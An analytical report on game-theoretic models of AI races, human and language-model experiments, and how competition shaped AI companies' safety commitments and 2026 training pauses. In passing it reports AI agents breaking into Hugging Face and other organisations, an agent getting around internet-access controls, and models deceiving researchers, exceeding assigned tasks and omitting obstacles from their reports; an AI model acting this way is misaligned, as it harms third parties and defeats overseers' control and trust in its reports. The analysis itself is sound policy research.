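Developers also learn to make a technology safer over time, so a state may do better to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds the option of waiting. In its model, two states gain knowledge at random over time. In each period, a state can wait, use a modest version of the technology that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too. A state that has fully mastered the technology no longer risks causing a disaster.

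In the earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead always makes the leader safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the effect of a lead depends on the state that is behind. If enmity is moderate or that state is weak, it takes fewer risks, and the danger grows if it catches up. But a capable and highly hostile state may cut corners while it is behind because it has no other way to win, and the leader may take more risks in response. In that case, the danger falls once the two states are level.

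This complicates the case for slowing China with export controls. The controls would make the race safer if they left China so far behind that it gave up. But if they kept China a few months behind and convinced it that the United States meant to dominate it, they might leave China in the most dangerous position in the model. Chinese developers are capable, but it is much harder to judge how hostile the relationship is in the model's sense.

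Stafford and his co-authors also found that safety research can sometimes increase the overall risk. If the most powerful version of a technology becomes slightly safer, a state that would have used the modest version may switch to the powerful one, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Beyond some level of safety, further improvements reduce the overall risk, but greater enmity between states never does. When the model had more than one equilibrium, Stafford and his co-authors studied the one with the lowest risk, so their results describe fairly well-behaved rivals.

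### Testing the models on people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play for money in a version of Han's repeated race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

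The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had always played unsafe then had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. The risk was proportionally smaller for winners who had played unsafe less often, and losers had none.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose safe would earn an average of 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe would each average about 61 in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group. Pairs in the two riskier groups therefore had a strong shared interest in safety.

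They often failed to act on it. Across all groups, people chose unsafe in 56 per cent of the first five rounds, according to a later analysis by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting the data, that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but found almost no difference. How willing people were to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either. The group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which the researchers added later, seems to have played unsafe somewhat more often than the other two. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and regressions do not.)

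An opponent's last move was a much better predictor. After an opponent played unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same in the next round roughly doubled. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose unsafe less often when both players had just chosen safe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers found both patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on either.

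A simple version of the theory matched the human results poorly. With strong pressure to copy successful strategies, it predicted unsafe play 98 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent, and only 2 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han got closer to the human results by adding a lot of random behaviour to the model.

Another possible reason is that the model's players can only play safe throughout, play unsafe throughout, or copy their opponent after the first round. Real players can also make an occasional unsafe choice, which a severe penalty for constant unsafe play may do little to discourage. Even in the 90 per cent group, a player who makes one unsafe choice in nine rounds runs only a 10 per cent risk of a setback and wins the race against someone who always plays safe, for an expected payoff of about 99 units instead of 59.

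The experiment does not show that competition caused the unsafe play, because every participant had a rival. A group playing alone, with the same speeds and risks, would have helped separate the effect of competition from the attraction of higher pay. The participants were also risking their own small winnings rather than other people's lives, and their behaviour may not predict well how executives would act with lawyers, engineers and regulators around them.

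### Testing the models on language models

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including both researchers from the human experiment, had language models play the same game. They compared 60 sets of choices from each of seven models with those of 340 people. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human average, but it responded much less to its opponent's moves than people did.

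These rates are weak evidence about how the models would behave in a real race. Describing the company's executive in the instructions as a risk-taker instead of a cautious person raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The larger models may understand the game better, but a low rate of unsafe choices could still come from confusion or the wording of the prompt.

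The same study included races with three to five players. Under Han's theory, unsafe play should become more common as the group grows. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, and the payoffs changed with the number of players, so this is a weak test of the theory.

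### What the models leave out

The teams in Armstrong's 2013 model choose once and cannot respond to what happens next. Real developers can watch one another for years, make agreements and retaliate against a rival that breaks one, and in some game-theory models this makes restraint stable. They can also learn from accidents. An accident in Armstrong's model destroys everything of value, but the accidents of 2026 were survivable and led OpenAI to pause some of its work. A developer that expects smaller accidents to come first has more reason to take precautions early, because it could lose its lead after an accident.

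The models also treat a rival's progress as independent of the leader's, so they leave out the way Chinese companies slow down when American ones do. In Armstrong's scoring rule, more safety always means less speed, but even a developer that cared only about winning might want precautions that prevent theft or make its product more reliable. Han's game simplifies safety even further, because a team must be either safe or unsafe in each round, whereas a company chooses among dozens of precautions, some far more burdensome than others.

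These omissions make the models too pessimistic, but the models also assume that every player knows exactly how dangerous each choice is, which makes them too optimistic. Real developers disagree about the danger, and the one that most underestimates it will probably skip the most precautions and gain the most speed. The winner of a real race may therefore be more reckless than any team in the models, even if it doesn't hate its rivals or want to take a risk.

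## How competition changes safety practice inside AI companies

The models in the previous section predict that a developer takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. Company records can help test this prediction, because several AI companies say in their safety policies what they will do if a rival is careless. Evidence of what the companies actually did is less complete, and some of it from 2026 goes against the prediction.

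### Promises that depend on a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. In terms of Armstrong's model, this was a promise to have no enmity towards a careful rival, which would remove OpenAI's reason to cut corners. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one way the company had tried to give itself good incentives.

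In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The promise was easy to make then, and OpenAI alone would decide which projects qualified. By 2026 Anthropic could fairly claim to be a safety-conscious rival at the frontier, so the promise might have become hard to keep. That April, OpenAI published new principles that left it out, according to Euronews (2026). Altman had recently written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this has a reason not to help any single project win, however careful it is, but the belief also suits a company that wants to keep competing.

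In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to test models for dangerous capabilities. It wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the change to its requirements, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

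The clause has some logic, but only for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model, blocking that help in a second model prevents little harm. A model that escapes its developer's control, however, is an additional danger even if a rival's model has already escaped. And if every developer had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the most reckless one. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, as a critic of the framework.

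Other companies have similar provisions. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 safety framework that it might not adopt the safeguards it described if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In its own framework from the same year, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an equally dangerous model from a rival could make Meta's model easier to release.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

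In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind from an AI company. It listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version without this pledge.

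The pledge had always had an exception, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the rules widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could therefore have set the pledge aside because of an ordinary competitor well before 2026, although many people outside the company thought the pledge was binding.

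Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it could not meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, RAND judges that protecting a model against the most capable foreign intelligence services is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

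Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, contains the company's fullest argument about competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would "set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the race argument applied to companies instead of countries. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the pledge because of what it expected rivals to do.

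Anthropic replaced the pledge with commitments for three situations:

- If it is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
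- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

A "highly capable" model is, roughly, one that can replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first commitment is close to Armstrong's result that a leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger. The weak point of the first two commitments is the evidence they require. Anthropic will seldom know for certain what its rivals are about to build or how well they protect it, and without that knowledge neither commitment requires a delay. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

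Williams and Freund worried mainly that, without the pledge, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought that pausing work because the danger was too great would have been a credible signal, which governments and competitors might have noticed. A report that calls the risk too high but defends releasing the model anyway would probably have much less effect. They feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and argued that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation. thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise from an AI company worthless.

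Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Williams and Freund ended up with a fairly favorable view of the revision because they thought it better for the company to admit that it would not pause than to leave in place a promise it would break. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

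Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and it now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. In October 2026 it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its protections against biological weapons. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and it does not treat the goals as firm commitments.

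### Shorter tests and late reports

The best-known evidence that competition has shortened safety testing comes from anonymous sources. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that testers sometimes had only days to examine a new model. One said that GPT-4's testers had six months, and some blamed competitive pressure for the shorter testing. OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. In its revised Preparedness Framework, it relied more on automated tests to speed up releases but had not abandoned human testing, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

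METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, said publicly that it had relatively little time to examine OpenAI's o3 before its release that April. This supports part of the anonymous account, though METR could not know whether competition was the reason. People who talk to reporters about their employer may also be unhappy with it for other reasons, and a week of automated testing might find as much as a month of manual work.

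Outsiders can check whether and when a company publishes a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first, brief safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. All three cases suggest that the companies were rushing or gave publication a low priority, but a company can test a model thoroughly and still be slow to write up the results.

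In February 2025, Google also dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had adopted the pledge in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, defended the change by citing a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. This is unusually direct evidence, since named executives gave the race as a reason. But OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all opened their models to American defence or intelligence work during 2024, so Google may have been more worried about losing government contracts to them than about China.

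### Competition can also raise standards

Dario Amodei argues that competition can push safety up as well as down. In a *race to the bottom*, each company lowers its safety level because the others might. In a *race to the top*, companies gain by raising it. Amodei describes one way this works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

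Amodei is hardly neutral, but companies do copy one another's policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks. But companies may copy weaker safeguards as well as stronger ones, which is why Williams and Freund worried about the example Anthropic set in 2026. Amodei also accepts that his strategy works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

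Competition can weaken safeguards even when nobody is trying to save time. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that neither company has fully kept the promise because both have trade secrets to protect.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Within six months, OpenAI slowed down alone. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave as reasons its agents' attack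 on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework. The company also moved resources to safety work, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI began a broader pause in late September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models. Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had got around controls on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. In mid-November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the pause as brief and said that training had only recently resumed, without internet access for the models, so the pause could have lasted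 up to about seven weeks.

OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder public explanation, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

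The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new model. According to the report, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That is uncomfortably close to one of the reasons OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. The new model may still be much better than GPT-6.1, since the comparison is with the older GPT-6.

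Anthropic's first pauses also followed accidents. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In August it said it had halted some cybersecurity tests and had paused, for several weeks, its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access.

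On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had moved the *pre-training* of its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the delay in training and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Dozens of engineers had already moved to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of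 the lost time.

The six-week delay that Anthropic chose to accept is about a fifth of the seven-month lead that American models have over Chinese ones. It is also about five times as long as the eight-day delay in the section on compliance costs, even though that calculation assumed costs ten times the estimate. Most reporting laws would therefore delay Anthropic far less than it has chosen to delay itself.

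Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. The delay is weaker evidence than a pause in training, because companies often release products late and safety is a more flattering explanation than an ordinary technical problem.

Staff accounts suggest that companies may hold back more models. According to Exame, more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions told Axios that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to control and that some might never be released to the public. The companies have confirmed only specific precautions and are still releasing models.

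### What the pauses cost

Neither company has published a figure for what its pauses cost. Amodei called Anthropic's delays "costly". According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. They were proposing industry-wide standards, so they had a reason to emphasise the disadvantage of acting alone.

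Rivals did not stop while OpenAI was paused. Anthropic kept releasing models that autumn, including updates to its most powerful ones, but there is no sign that it sped up to exploit the pause. OpenAI does not seem to have fallen far behind. It claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, and investors were discussing valuing OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 before Anthropic announced its longer delay, and in December it was too early to tell whether OpenAI would gain from that delay.

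### Whether competition was the cause

The timing of the safety cuts in early 2025 fits the theory that competition lowers safety, but it can't separate the effect of DeepSeek from that of the new president. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, the day Trump took office. Google dropped its weapons pledge two weeks later, and the reports of shorter testing and OpenAI's clause about careless rivals both appeared in April. Under Trump, companies that already found safeguards burdensome could weaken them at less political risk.

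Companies may also have changed their minds about the danger, or found cheaper ways to test. Anthropic's revision is the best evidence of competition's effect because the company explained its reasoning at length, but competition was not its only reason. Even without rivals, Anthropic could not have achieved the strictest security by itself. A company with no rivals could have waited until that security was possible, but Anthropic thought waiting would let less careful developers take the lead.

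Concern for safety is not the only possible explanation for OpenAI's pauses. Breaking into other people's computers can bring lawsuits and criminal investigations, so a company that cared only about profit might have paused too. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much of it. A pause in training can free chips for paying customers, so the shortage would have made pausing less expensive than usual.

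The pauses show that competition doesn't always prevent a leading company from slowing down. Competition may still have had an effect, because OpenAI might have paused for longer if Anthropic and Google had not been so close. A company's own explanation is weak evidence, since the company can blame its rivals when it weakens a safeguard and credit its principles when it delays a product.

Anthropic's November delay is harder to dismiss, because no accident forced it and the company now has shareholders who expect growth. But Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before the announcement, and its main rival had only just resumed training. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic extended the delay in January while OpenAI was visibly taking its customers.

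## When slowing down is in a competitor's own interest

The fifth premise of the race argument is that the rival will not restrain itself, whatever its competitor does. Some people in the race say this is untrue of them. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, and neither man offered to stop first.

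### How the cost of disaster changes the game

Suppose two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 6. If both race, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 8 and its rival gets 0. Racing also risks a disaster that would harm both states, so each state that races lowers both states' expected payoffs by *K*. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other state faces the same choices.

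| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 6 | 0 − *K* |
| **Race** | 8 − *K* | 4 − 2*K* |

If *K* is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival pauses, and 2 instead of −1 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2, although each would have got 6 if both had paused. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. The fifth premise is true in this game.

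If *K* is 3, a state whose rival pauses gets 6 by pausing and 5 by racing. If its rival races, it gets −3 by pausing and −2 by racing. Each state does best by matching its rival, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, though both states prefer mutual pausing. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*, because each side wants to pause if the other does but fears pausing alone. The game takes this form when *K* is between 2 and 4. At *K* = 5, a state does better to pause even if its rival races (−5 instead of −6), so each side pauses whatever the other does.

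The last change happens only because a second racer adds to the danger. If one racing state made a disaster just as likely as two, a state would have no reason to pause while its rival raced.

In the trust dilemma, a state can have reason to pause without being certain that its rival will. At *K* = 3, it should pause if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to pause. At *K* = 3.5, the threshold falls to 25 per cent.

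### Whether the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that it is, starting from what advocates of racing believe. Suppose that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A rival would then see a project to build it as a threat to its own survival and might attack before the project was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enough power to overthrow their own democracy. So if the advantage is that large, *K* is large too.

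In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table they printed is a trust dilemma only if the second player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too. They conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be enough.

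They also describe a case in which a rational government would build superintelligence. The government thinks building it would carry a 10 per cent risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. If it thought the chance of China building was only 5 per cent, it would hold back, even though the technology would be just as dangerous.

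Critics doubt that rivals would trust each other that much. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would keep developing them for fear that the other was doing so in secret. The American Enterprise Institute has objected that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

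In the table's terms, these critics think the payoff from pausing alone is far below 0. Suppose it is −8, before subtracting *K*. At *K* = 3 a state should then pause only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that its rival will pause too, instead of 50 per cent, even though the payoffs from mutual pausing and mutual racing have not changed. Katzke and Futerman say that the confidence a state needs falls as the difference between those two payoffs grows, but it also depends on how much a state loses if it trusts a rival that cheats. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would mean permanent subjection can accept that the race is a trust dilemma and still refuse to stop without very good evidence that China has stopped.

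### A model with a leader and a laggard

The two states in the table are equally capable. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give one state a lead, Δ. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W*, the winner's advantage, ranges from 0 to 1. Both states lose *C* in a disaster, and *C* can be larger than anything a state could win. (In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster was never worse than losing to the most hated rival.) Uncertainty, σ, is meant to reflect doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas it makes the winner harder to predict from the states' capabilities.

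A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, its superintelligence has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A state that pauses gives up that speed and eliminates the risk. Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes. In *Preemption* both states race, and in *Safe Harmony* both pause. *Trust* is the trust dilemma, and in *Subversion* the leader pauses while the laggard races. The formulas in their appendix give these examples if the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1:

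| Lead, Δ | Cost of disaster, *C* | Leader | Laggard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Races | Races | Preemption |
| 0 | 3 | Copies its rival | Copies its rival | Trust |
| 0 | 10 | Pauses | Pauses | Safe Harmony |
| 0.2 | 2 | Pauses | Races | Subversion |

For two equally capable states, Preemption ends when *C* reaches about 1.6, and Safe Harmony begins at about 8.9. At *C* = 3, each state's expected payoff is 0.50 if both pause and −0.03 if both race. If only one pauses, the expected payoff is 0.33 for the state that races and −0.19 for the state that pauses. Each state should therefore pause if it is at least about 48 per cent confident that the other will.

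Opponents of an American slowdown worry about subversion, where the laggard races while the leader pauses. With a lead of 0.2, this raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 per cent, if both states pause, to 38 per cent, but it brings a roughly 6 per cent risk of disaster. The leader knows this and still does better by pausing, because it would probably win anyway and racing would add to the danger. If *C* rises above about 3.6, the laggard pauses too. The Chinese officials and engineers who do not intend to hold back while they are behind seem to resemble this laggard.

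Roussel and colleagues assumed the 15 per cent figure, basing it loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of extinction risk in these surveys is often about 5 per cent, although between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in one large survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The respondents were estimating the danger of advanced AI in general, not how much of it a pause would remove. If the assumed figure is lowered to 5 per cent, the boundaries for equally capable states move from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 2.9 and 5.2, which changes the outcome at *C* = 2 from Trust to Preemption.

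The word "moratorium" is also slightly misleading here. A state that pauses in this model can still win the race, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. The model therefore compares careful development with hasty development. It has little bearing on a ban under which nobody builds superintelligence, or on a pause that ends before anyone has learned to make it safe.

The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence since October 2025. Anyone can check the algebra, but the authors' sympathies may have influenced their assumptions and probably influenced their claim that a moratorium is becoming more likely. Roussel and colleagues base that claim on open letters, opinion polls and government action since 2023, which they think show that people now see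 *C* as higher. One of their examples, Joe Biden's executive order on AI, is no longer in force.

### A race in which developers can change speed

Real developers choose between pausing and racing more than once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can, at any time, choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Each firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, which includes technical research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, so a firm that keeps racing will eventually get ahead of safety.

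There is no danger until a firm's capability rises above the safety line. Once the more capable firm crosses it, both firms face a *hazard*, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends all their future profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's rises. If both advance together at full speed, each firm's profit grows at α − β.

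Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that are level, and exactly on the safety line, would do at least as well by both *pacing* (moving at speed *g*) as by both racing. The calculation is easiest if the hazard above the line is a constant, λ. Suppose each firm's profit starts at 1 and the firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. If both pace, profits grow at *g*(α − β) without any risk, so their total value is

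*P* = 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

If both race, profits grow faster, but the firms may lose everything at any moment. The hazard works like an addition to the discount rate:

*R* = 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is at least as good if *P* ≥ *R*, which means that its denominator must be no larger. The discount rate cancels out, leaving

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by slowing down. If *g* is 0.6 and α − β is 0.10, profits grow at 10 per cent a year when both firms race and 6 per cent when both pace. The condition therefore requires a hazard of at least 0.04 a year, or about a 4 per cent annual chance of disaster. If the hazard rises as the firms get further above the line, λ is the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

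Below this cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot keep pacing along the safety line. Above a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium but constant racing is not. If a firm leads a rival that always races, the rival's progress reduces the leader's profits whether or not the leader slows down, so β does not affect its choice. By slowing to the speed of safety, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. If α is 0.25, the higher cutoff is 10 per cent a year. Between 4 and 10 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other.

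Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. Raising *g* from 0.6 to 0.8 would halve both cutoffs in this example.

However, pacing depends on where the firms start. If they are already above the line, even a complete pause leaves them in danger until safety catches up. With a hazard of 6 per cent a year and a discount rate of 15 per cent, two equally capable firms would pause if safety could catch up within about 1.8 years, but would keep racing if that took longer. Postponing safety work could therefore remove the firms' own reason to slow down later.

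### When the laggard races and the leader waits

In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader sometimes races a little further before it waits, and if safety is too far behind, the leader may never wait. While the leader waits, the other firm's racing adds no danger, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. Once the two firms are level, they slow down together.

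On this view, a laggard that races may still be willing to cooperate later. But cooperation requires the leader to give up its lead and trust the laggard to slow down once it catches up. Amodei, who wants democracies to keep a lead over China, would not accept this arrangement between countries. Two companies in the same country might find it easier, especially if they expected the law to stop either from racing ahead.

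The disagreement is partly about whether anyone can win the race permanently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits rise and fall gradually, so a laggard that catches up cannot destroy the leader, whereas in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard that races past a cautious leader may win everything. Fudenberg and Koh think their results "might also apply" to the United States and China, but the results are least likely to apply if superintelligence would let one country dominate the other for good.

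Their firms also care only about their own profits. A firm would start pacing at a lower hazard if it worried about harm to everyone else, and at a higher one if it expected somebody else to pay for the disaster and its own business to survive.

### What each side can see

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where companies use models internally before release, so each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed lag. A firm can then promise to pace, race in secret until the lag runs out, and have a lead by the time its rival notices. The rival will probably start racing too, but it may never close the gap. The longer the lag, the more a firm gains by cheating.

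With the numbers used above (and β = 0.15), pacing can be sustained with a lag of up to about four years if the hazard is 6 per cent a year. The limit falls to just under two years at 5 per cent and about 11 months at 4.5 per cent. These results depend on invented growth and discount rates, so they are not forecasts. They suggest that a few months of secrecy matter mainly when the case for pacing is marginal, while a government project hidden for years could undermine even a fairly strong case. The model also treats hidden systems as harmless until a firm deploys them, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment.

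One remedy is to let outsiders see the hidden work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing evaluators inside the companies, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow. They could tell each company what the other was developing, but China would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies.

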